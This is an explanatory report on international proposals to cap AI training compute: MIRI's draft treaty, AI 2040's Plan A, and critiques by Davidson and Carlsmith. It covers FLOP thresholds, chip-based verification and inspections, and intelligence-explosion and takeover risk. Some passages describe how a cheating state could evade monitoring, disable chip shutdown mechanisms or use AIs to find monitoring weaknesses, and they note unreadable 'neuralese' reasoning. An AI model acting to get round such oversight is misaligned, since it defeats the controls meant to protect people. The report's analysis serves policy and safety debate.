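Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their agreement divides training runs into three groups:

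- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance and submit to monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

For the middle group, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could approve it only if it used methods from an approved list. Officials could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training.

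People could keep using existing models. Many of these exceed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of them, so a ban on using them would not work. But nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Officials could also make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

The agreement would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered facility open to inspection. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins.

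Software progress would undermine this arrangement. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match one at the original ceiling after a little over four years, and 16 chips could complete it in a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban both large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable. They dislike restricting research but think capability would keep growing through whichever of the two was left unrestricted.

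A Coalition Technical Body would run the system and propose changes to the thresholds. An Executive Council would oversee it, starting with only the United States and China as members, each of which could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

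Scher and colleagues see the vetoes as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But the vetoes would also let either country block a reduction that the other thought urgent. If a new algorithm made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the two governments would have a month to agree.

### Why the ceiling is below existing models

Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that was never the largest of its time, used about four times the limit. The MIRI team doesn't think models of that period were dangerous enough by themselves to justify a ban. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI would still start with such a low limit.

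The main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't settle this, because they have the weakness Hooker described and also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it may be too late to contain a dangerous model by the time developers can test it.

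MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. If software efficiency tripled each year, a 10^24 FLOP training run would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, which is about the level of DeepSeek-R1. The limit was therefore set below the frontier partly to allow for software progress during the negotiations. MIRI thought recent progress was faster than threefold, so the allowance may have been too small.

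Another reason was that existing models seemed close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological weapons. AI also seemed to be speeding up research inside the companies. If AI that could do this research spread widely, a ban on the research would be much harder to check.

Earlier treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But a government can count warships and knows roughly what each one can do. The argument for 10^24 rests on uncertainty about what a given amount of compute can do, and the same argument could justify 10^23 or 10^22. MIRI says it isn't attached to the exact figures and expects negotiators to revise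 them.

### How inspectors would check

Miotti and Wasil leave most of the verification to later talks. Countries would report their "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, though Miotti and Wasil don't define "large", and would negotiate a procedure for independent inspections. Countries would also have to rehearse emergencies, for example by showing that they could stop a training run before or just after it crossed the ceiling. PauseAI lists many possible verification methods, including chip tracking, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers.

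Aguirre would use the chips themselves to enforce the limits. Each chip would contain a secret key for signing messages, and a regulator could license it for a set number of operations, after which it would need new permission. The regulator could also check where a chip was by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers away. Companies would send usage figures but wouldn't have to reveal their models or data.

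He thinks existing chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues disagree, at least when a government might cheat. They expect that chip owners could get around the security of current hardware or decline to install an update, and that reliable versions would take another two to five years. Until then, they want inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the data centers. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, because with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

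Enforcing a compute limit starts with finding the chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its power lines and waste heat are visible from satellites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 as well. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. For clusters that small, police and inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and informants. Sales records would miss many chips, because smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

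Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), which summarizes their comparison of eight proposals, treats detecting hidden capacity as the problem that decides whether enforcement works. They left consumer graphics chips out of the comparison and did not assess whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. An agreement that kept lowering its compute ceiling would eventually have to address that question.

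MIRI concedes that it probably isn't possible to monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. The draft's main text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above that size, but in an appendix's schedule the smallest clusters take until the second year. Under that schedule, authorities register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. Starting with the largest makes sense because most of the world's AI chips are in a small number of large facilities.

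### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues didn't expect any government to sign their agreement soon, so they described stages by which countries might work up to it. They presented these stages as one possible scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate the limits in the third stage while testing ways to verify them, and put the full agreement into force in the fourth. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then eventually building superintelligence.

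The early stages include only a reporting threshold, so the first ceiling on compute is the final one, 10^24 FLOP. If negotiations took three years and training compute kept growing 5x a year, the largest training runs would be 125 times larger by the time the ceiling took effect, and companies would have much more to give up. An interim growth limit, which the stages don't include, could reduce that problem.

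In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue and incident channel with China. These resemble parts of the second stage, but neither government has presented them as steps toward a ceiling.

### Does any draft allow a yearly increase?

None of the proposals in the table has a ceiling that rises automatically. In their summary, Miotti and Wasil expect countries to lower the ceiling at a yearly conference. Their agency could lift it only after finding compelling evidence that the agency could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. In theory, Aguirre's agency could raise its ceiling every year, but each increase would require evidence of safety. What is known of *A Narrow Path* doesn't suggest a yearly increase either.

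The closest thing to a yearly growth limit is Scher and colleagues' clause on chip factories, which would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion" for approved uses. It is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Larger training runs would remain illegal no matter how many chips existed. The later *AI 2040* scenario does include a yearly cap on hardware growth.

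The campaigners' beliefs explain why they didn't want a scheduled rise. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and doubled every year would reach Aguirre's 10^27 after ten years, whether or not anyone had learned to control a system trained with that much compute. Someone who thinks safety research mainly needs more time between models might accept that. But someone who thinks there is an unknown point beyond which a single mistake kills everyone would not, and would want the limit to depend on evidence rather than a schedule.

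In October 2025 campaigners published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of the year, according to Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference paper. The statement did not include a compute figure.

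### How people responded

One commenter told MIRI that its ceiling might look politically impossible because it was a tenth of the threshold in EU law and a hundredth of the one in California's. He suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political reasons and not from a safety analysis. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis, and that this might also help regulators who were setting thresholds at the time. The gap is wider than the difference in numbers, because MIRI would ban training that those laws allow.

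Another commenter had the opposite worry, that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in a little over a day. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so he wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing one. Scher and colleagues partly share this worry, which is why they want to stop research that would reveal how to build a superintelligence with so little compute. But when a reader asked how officials would decide which research to ban, one of the team admitted that they didn't yet have good answers.

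The limit of 16 chips also drew objections. A reader calculated that such a cluster would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, and suggested allowing about 64 chips. The team answered that the right comparison was with the ceiling of 10^24, which 16 chips could reach in about two years at lower precision and 64 chips could reach in six months.

People also disagreed on the more basic question of whether to stop at all. Some researchers who favor a slower, controlled transition argued that a ban on AI research would also hold back safety research, because safety researchers learn more from capable models and can use them as assistants. One of them had run simulations of a long halt, in which the agreement often broke down. A defender of the MIRI plan replied that the international body could grant safety researchers more compute when they needed it. Scher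 and colleagues had written that relying on AI to solve the safety problem would be an irresponsible gamble, since the first systems able to help might not be trustworthy.

Others doubted that a ceiling would stop progress even if everyone obeyed it. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* estimated that a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow AI by a factor of two to four, because developers would keep improving efficiency and would spread training over many sites. If so, a fixed ceiling on compute would work much like a limit on the growth of capability, though at a rate nobody had chosen. *AI Breakout Time*, another LessWrong post, argued that the limit should be based on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the agreement, rather than on compute or chips.

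Other objections were political. One critic thought *A Narrow Path* rested on unrealistic assumptions about how China's one-party system works. A reader of the MIRI draft asked why any superpower would permanently give up so much control, and how a president would persuade business leaders to accept it. A team member replied that they were imagining a world where leaders already feared superintelligence. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while those that refused would lose access to new ones and might face sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes. The team member was less confident in the terms for leaving the agreement, which would require a country to give up or disable its large clusters first.

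No leading AI company is known to have replied publicly to any of these drafts. The closest to a reply is Cohere's general criticism of compute thresholds. No government is known to have endorsed a draft or offered to negotiate one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI was still promoting the agreement in May 2026, when it published a shorter version, *Summary* (2026), for people unlikely to read more than fifty pages.

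## How would AI 2040's yearly cap on compute work?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let compute grow every year up to a limit, whereas treaty campaigners wanted fixed ceilings. The plan comes from AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The six authors recommend the policies in the scenario and present their effects as predictions.

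AI 2040 is written as a story because its authors think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe, in detail, a plausible world in which they succeed. The story gives the cap dates and quantities that other people can check.

### Steps toward the cap

Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized an interview with Kokotajlo in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, write that the deal would start by requiring data centers that train frontier models to publish the models' designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centers that only serve customers could stay private. Openness should speed up safety research and make it easier to notice when someone breaks the rules.

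From about 2030, the participating countries (the Consortium) keep software progress near zero. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. MIRI's draft agreement would instead ban much of that research. AI systems continue to improve, mostly because companies have more chips.

The yearly cap comes a little later, when AI-run industry starts to expand very fast. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, Consortium countries confine this industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centers, and let total production of robots and compute grow by at most 4x a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute.

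Tradable permits enforce the cap. A government issues a fixed number of permits, and a company that wants more than its share has to buy them from someone else. Demand in the scenario is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the reviewer would have expected a higher price. For compute, officials also need to know where chips go after they leave the factory, since the owner of a hidden data center would not buy permits.

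A secret project might try to get around the cap by using ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that such a project would need 5 to 10% of all the computers in the world, which nobody could gather unnoticed. Gathering enough would become easier if the world made many more computers. If consumer production seemed likely to roughly double, the plan suggests extending the permits to consumer chips, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both.

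### How fast would compute grow?

One of the plan's supplements gives the growth of the world's compute stock in orders of magnitude. Tom Davidson, a sympathetic critic of the plan, quotes its figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Converted to yearly factors, they look like this:

| Period | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor | Time to double | Growth over the period |
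|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2033 | About 0.7 | 5x | 5 months | 630x |
| 2034 to 2039 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.3x to 2x | 1 to 3 years | 4x to 63x |

With the middle rate of 0.2 in the later years, the stock grows about 10,000-fold in ten years.

The deal lets hardware growth rise above today's rate in the early 2030s before slowing it down. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's figure for the latest year was 2.6x. The middle rate for the later years happens to match the one Cleo Nardo proposed in 2023, though Nardo applied it to the largest training run.

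The 4x limit doesn't quite fit these figures. If production grew 4x every year, growth in the total stock would also settle at 4x, not 5x. Timing probably explains the difference, because the review dates the cap to 2032, two years into the faster period. The limit is also too loose to explain the slowdown after 2033. At the middle rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, the world would add less computing power in 2034 than in 2033, so something stricter than a 4x limit must be holding production back by then.

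The American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents is also very large. The world had about 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Without a deal, the world would reach 5 billion around the start of 2032 if compute grew 2.6x a year, or in late 2030 if it grew 3.3x a year. The cap would restrict companies only once robots and AI were building chips much faster than people can.

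### Does "one doubling per year" refer to compute?

Rodriguez and Cox write that nations cap growth at "one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". This is best read as a limit on economic growth, enforced through compute permits. The phrase comes straight after a figure of about 85% for yearly economic growth in 2032 and 2033, slightly less than a doubling, while compute grows roughly 5x a year in the same period. A 2x limit on compute would also contradict the 4x in the review. The two are easy to mix up because the compute stock also grows by at most one doubling a year after 2033.

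The reviewer thinks a forecast of over 80% growth a year is too high, and guesses 30 to 60% under the weaker restrictions that governments seem likely to choose.

### A cap on the stock of compute

The cap limits how much computing power exists, but not the size of a training run. Five billion H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their top speed, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about four minutes. Under the cap alone, a company that owned 1% of them could spend three months on a single run and use about 300 times as much compute as Grok 4 took.

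The cap also covers chips that run finished models, unlike the limit OpenAI described in February 2023. A company therefore can't get around the cap by buying chips to serve customers and later using them for training.

Much of the slowdown in capability would come from the separate rules for software. If better algorithms would otherwise triple what developers get from the same compute each year, the rate MIRI's team cited, effective compute could rise 15x a year while the stock grows 5x. It would rise only 5x if the Consortium holds software still. In the later years, at the middle rate, effective compute would rise 1.6x a year with the software rules and 4.8x without them. The second figure is close to the current growth in companies' training compute.

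Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task, the countries also stop nearly all further gains in ability. They can continue this pause until safety is solved. New chips then mostly add more AI workers instead of smarter ones.

One reader objected that the plan's requirement that companies publish their algorithms could help someone find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A cap on the world's chips would do little to prevent that. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier models have been rare, and saw no reason for them to become more common under the plan. That record is reassuring for a few years, but less so for the more than ten years the plan has to last.

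### Davidson's objection

Davidson worries about what would happen to all this compute if the deal broke down. The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each better system makes the next improvement faster. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the streets with dry tinder. Critics of the six-month pause feared the same overhang, but under this plan it would build up for a decade with governments' approval.

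AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5x faster. Davidson's calculation follows from that:

speed-up = 5^n, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute since 2030

By the start of 2033 the stock of chips has grown roughly 100-fold, or two tenfold increases, so an explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as in 2030. By 2040 there have been about four tenfold increases, so it would run 5^4 = 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

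The 2040 speed-up depends heavily on the growth rates. It is about 240x if compute grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2033, and about 1,600x if it grows by 0.3. The estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion 5x faster matters even more, because the formula raises the 5 to the fourth power. If the explosion were only 3x faster, the 2040 speed-up would be 81x, and a year's progress would take four or five days. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the 5x can't be much more than an informed guess.

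A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted that extra chips could shorten a year to a day, because some steps in research take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, a researcher with a thousand times as many chips can run more experiments, but still has to wait a week to learn from the first batch. Developers might find ways around many such delays, but they would have to get around nearly all of them at once, without time to check whether their shortcuts worked. This is a good reason to distrust the one-day figure. It is a weaker objection to the 2033 figure, and an explosion that took two months instead of a year would still be hard for governments to stop.

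By the 2030s, compute would have built up, and so would a published collection of algorithms that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all of these algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion, and the fear that another would go first might tempt each of them to cheat.

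How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger.

The reviewer answers that the risk may depend less on speed than on how much researchers know about controlling AI when the explosion begins, and they would know more in 2040 than in 2030. People and AI systems would also have some control over the explosion's speed, so it wouldn't necessarily run as fast as possible. On this view, a breakdown in 2033 is the worse case, because researchers would have had only three extra years and the explosion could already be 25 times faster.

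### Threatening to destroy the data centers

AI Futures Project knew about the problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. The plan's main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips run only while they receive encrypted messages from the other country. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the data centers near it.

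If an explosion takes a day or two, inspectors who need several days to notice it will be too late. Even if they notice halfway through, the cheating country could copy its models and methods to a safe place and, after losing its data centers, rebuild with a head start. Davidson isn't an expert in verification, but he thinks reliable detection would be very difficult against a government that could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests making all AI systems refuse such work, though he admits that the people improving the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses.

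The attack might also fail. A country that planned to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the other side's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centers. Davidson would therefore forbid countries to keep military forces near their own data centers. The arrangement gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and could do little if China and Europe cheated together.

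Davidson's greatest concern is that if one country cheated, the other would decide not to attack. Nuclear deterrence keeps each side from striking because it knows the other would strike back, whereas this safeguard requires a country to strike even though it will lose its own data centers in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy both countries' data centers or join the race. Joining might look better, especially to a new leader who was less worried about AI than the one who signed the deal.

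The attack would also have to destroy much more than the data centers, because chip factories and robots could soon replace them. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against an attack like this. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch it without human approval. That would avoid human hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance for someone to recognize a false alarm.

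*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, another critique on LessWrong, adds that a country might use the threat for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, since each side would gain an easy way to cripple the other's economy. China might come out ahead if everyone's AI chips were destroyed, provided its economy depended on them less than America's did.

These doubts apply most strongly late in the plan, when the safeguard is most needed. In the first year or two, countries would have fewer chips to lose, and an explosion would take longer, leaving more time to detect it.

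### Should hardware or software grow first?

Davidson's alternative is to freeze hardware and let software advance slowly. Countries would ban new chip factories and additional compute, in effect capping the world's total stock of chips. Anyone who broke the deal would then have much less compute to use.

Davidson concedes that extra hardware is probably the safer way to make AI more capable. With plenty of chips, developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary text, which people can read and check. They would be under more pressure to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, if chips were scarce. But Davidson thinks researchers will have to learn to control such models eventually, and could do so with help from weaker systems they already trust.

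Algorithms are also easier to steal than data centers, so slow public progress could help secret projects. Davidson would respond with better security, algorithms that work well only on very large clusters, and software designed to run badly on the chips a secret project would probably have. These measures would make cheating harder, but someone would still have to show that they are feasible.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he prefers to start with software because that makes it easier to change course. If researchers found that they couldn't control the new models, governments could allow more factories and switch to hardware growth, although the factories would take time to build. A government that had started with hardware and then found that it couldn't detect cheating would have to destroy extremely valuable factories. This is a strong argument for starting with software,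 even for someone who doubts his estimates of speed.

AI 2040 also includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, a nearly complete pause of no fixed length. One author told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. A reviewer thinks it would carry a greater risk from secret projects and have less political support, because the economy would grow much more slowly. Under Plan A, the American government pays each citizen a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, which would give voters a reason to keep the deal.

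No one has worked out Davidson's alternative in as much detail as Plan A. The day after AI 2040 was published, one of its authors listed further research to be done and asked for rival plans written as equally concrete scenarios (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*).

### How would countries divide the cap?

A 4x limit for the whole world doesn't determine how much each country gets. The reviewer expects that division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious compromise between American and Chinese interests. A per-person limit on robots would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had. The positions would probably be reversed for compute, because the scenario gives the United States ten times as much compute as China before the deal. Negotiators would also argue over what counts as a robot.

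American politics could add to the difficulty. The reviewer can imagine Democrats demanding a strict cap on robots to protect jobs and Republicans demanding a loose one to create wealth. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two, since there is little danger at first that they would rapidly rebuild destroyed factories.

According to Forethought, the scenario's split of compute changes greatly by 2040:

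| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Under the deal, China goes from a tenth of America's compute to more than half. Because companies have to publish their algorithms, it catches up in software as well. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed any data centers, China would start the race from a much better position than it has today, with a large industrial base for building more compute.

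If both sides carried out their threats, much of this gain would disappear. The plan lets countries keep some chips in storage, out of the other side's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal, so China would return to about a tenth of America's compute. It would still know the best algorithms and probably how to make the best chips. The prospect of losing compute share gives China a reason not to attack if the United States cheats, since China would lose more of its relative position than the United States would.

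AI Futures Project sees the wider spread of AI as a benefit. It thinks the race could leave a very small group, or even one person, in control of the only superintelligent systems, and that this is less likely if many companies in many countries have systems of similar strength. Publishing algorithms also gives companies less reason to race to develop them, because they would have to share any advantage they gained. Davidson also worries about concentrated power, but he thinks a Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictator. Even so, he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like a version that preserves more of the present balance between the United States and China.

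## What do researchers say for and against limiting the speed?

Davidson and AI Futures Project disagree about whether hardware or software should grow first, but both want AI to advance more slowly than competition would push it. The usual reason is that safety work takes calendar time. Researchers need months to study a new model and test their methods of controlling it, and legislators and courts often need years. If the next model arrives sooner, everyone has to deal with it using what they learned about the last one.

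Some of the people building AI now agree. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Axios quoted Altman in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) as saying that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels".

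### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made the case for restraint at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He treats AI development as a series of stages, and argues that at each stage developers need enough time to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity. AI systems may do most of the safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but even AI systems will need some time. Carlsmith thinks many opponents of restraint never address this need for time. In his view, opponents who admit that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still refuse to slow down, are accepting that humanity would die in those scenarios.

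The argument supports being able to slow down more than it supports any particular speed. Carlsmith wants something like a responsible scaling policy that applies to everyone, with a safety standard to meet before each new stage and regular decisions about whether further delay is worthwhile. He thinks the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the problem for good is misleading. A yearly growth limit fits his argument only partly, because it would give researchers extra time at every stage but would not set a safety standard to meet.

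Supporters also hope that slower progress would mean smaller steps between models, so that researchers could catch a failure while it was still minor. A growth limit doesn't guarantee smaller steps, because a company could wait longer between models. At today's growth of 5x a year, a company that trains a new flagship model every six months uses about 2.2 times as much compute for each one as for the last. Under a limit of 2x a year, a company that waited three years could use eight times as much. To keep the steps small, regulators would also have to limit the increase in compute from one model to the next.

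Carlsmith's argument covers stopping as well as slowing. He is much more hopeful about a few years of restraint than about decades, because over decades governments change, countries leave agreements and secret projects catch up. He also expects the first few years to be the most useful, since researchers will make the easiest discoveries then.

His greatest worry is that restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve models without building any, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. But no neutral regulator exists between countries, so governments might merge AI development into a single project, or one country might use military dominance to make the others comply. This concern applies to any international limit strong enough to work, including a growth limit.

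### Software keeps improving

A limit on compute doesn't stop developers from finding better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how this would affect a limit of 2x a year if compute would otherwise grow 5x, assuming that software improves at the same speed with or without the limit.

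| Compute needed halves every | Growth in effective compute, no limit | Growth with a 2x limit | Time to make three years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 26x a year | 11x a year | 4.2 years |
| 8 months | 14x a year | 5.7x a year | 4.6 years |
| 14 months | 9x a year | 3.6x a year | 5.1 years |
| No software progress | 5x a year | 2x a year | 7 years |

Under the middle estimate, the limit delays the frontier by about a year and a half instead of four years. Automated research could shorten the delay further by speeding up the search for better algorithms.

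The best reply is that software progress depends on compute. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and many improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the second effect for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20x gain, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over the same period. An earlier estimate of ten years of algorithmic progress was 22,000x.

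These results are more useful for catching cheats than for slowing the leading companies. Someone with a small hidden cluster would gain much less from new algorithms than the usual estimates suggest. But the leading companies already train at around 10^26 FLOP or more, where new algorithms bring large gains, and a growth limit would still let them move to larger runs. The limit would hold back only the improvements that need a larger run than the year's allowance.

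Past averages may also not predict the next few years well. At 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains, counted in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A growth limit could therefore work well for years and then lose much of its effect because of one discovery.

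The other part of the reply depends on what the limit covers. If it applies only to the largest training run, companies can use their spare chips for experiments, and software might even improve faster. If it covers all the compute used for research, software progress should slow too. For example, if that progress took twice as long, so that the compute needed halved every 16 months, three years' progress would take about six and a half years, close to the seven in the last row of the table.

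The objection is right that a limit on training runs alone would delay progress less than the permitted growth rate suggests, though the delay would still be substantial. The objection applies to every rule based on compute, and most strongly to a fixed ceiling, because software would then be the main source of progress. It doesn't apply to a limit on capability, provided someone can measure capability.

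One advantage of a growth limit over a pause is that a secret rogue project would find it harder to catch up with the leader. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stopped completely, a rogue project with a tenth of its compute could catch up through better algorithms in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Under a growth limit, the leader would keep improving its software and could also double its compute each year, so the rogue project would fall further behind unless it found better methods than the leader or added chips faster.

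MIRI proposes that governments also restrict research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a country could do this fairly well at home, but that checking on a rival country would take a frightening amount of surveillance. He compares the problem to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to verify compliance and didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a huge weapons program for years.

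### The careful slow down while others race

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Carlsmith replies that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter wants to cooperate as long as the others do. In his example, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

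How much the country wants to win also matters. Going slowly gives it a 90% chance of a future it shares with its rival, while racing gives it a 50% chance of a future in which it leads. Going slowly is better if the country values the shared future at more than about 56% of the value of leading. Many governments would probably accept that if they believed the numbers.

Carlsmith admits that a government that sees no danger will race regardless and won't want an agreement. In September, Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). Carlsmith's example shows that cooperation can be rational for countries that take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the United States and China are in that position now. It also gives both countries a reason not to announce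 in advance that the other will cheat, because each may race only because it expects the other to race.

Any restraint that leaves out a serious competitor faces this objection, but the competitor would catch up more slowly under a growth limit than under a pause. Suppose a country outside the agreement has a tenth of the leaders' training compute and increases it 5x a year. It would catch up in about 17 months if the leaders stopped increasing their compute, and in about 30 months if they increased it 2x a year.

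A growth limit on compute would also be easier for rivals to check than a system of safety approvals. To approve an American model, an international body might need to see how it worked, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that its secrets would soon reach China. Under a growth limit or a fixed ceiling, inspectors would need to verify only how much compute each developer used.

This objection is very strong against a growth limit that one company adopts alone, but much weaker against a national law, which would slow all of a country's developers together. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He thinks AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The objection holds between countries until enough governments believe in the danger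 and can check on each other.

### Would an agreement between companies be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They usually treat agreements to restrict output this way.

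*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a possible agreement between AI developers. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had taken adequate precautions. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each.

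| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
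| Legal requirement | A law makes developers pause | None |

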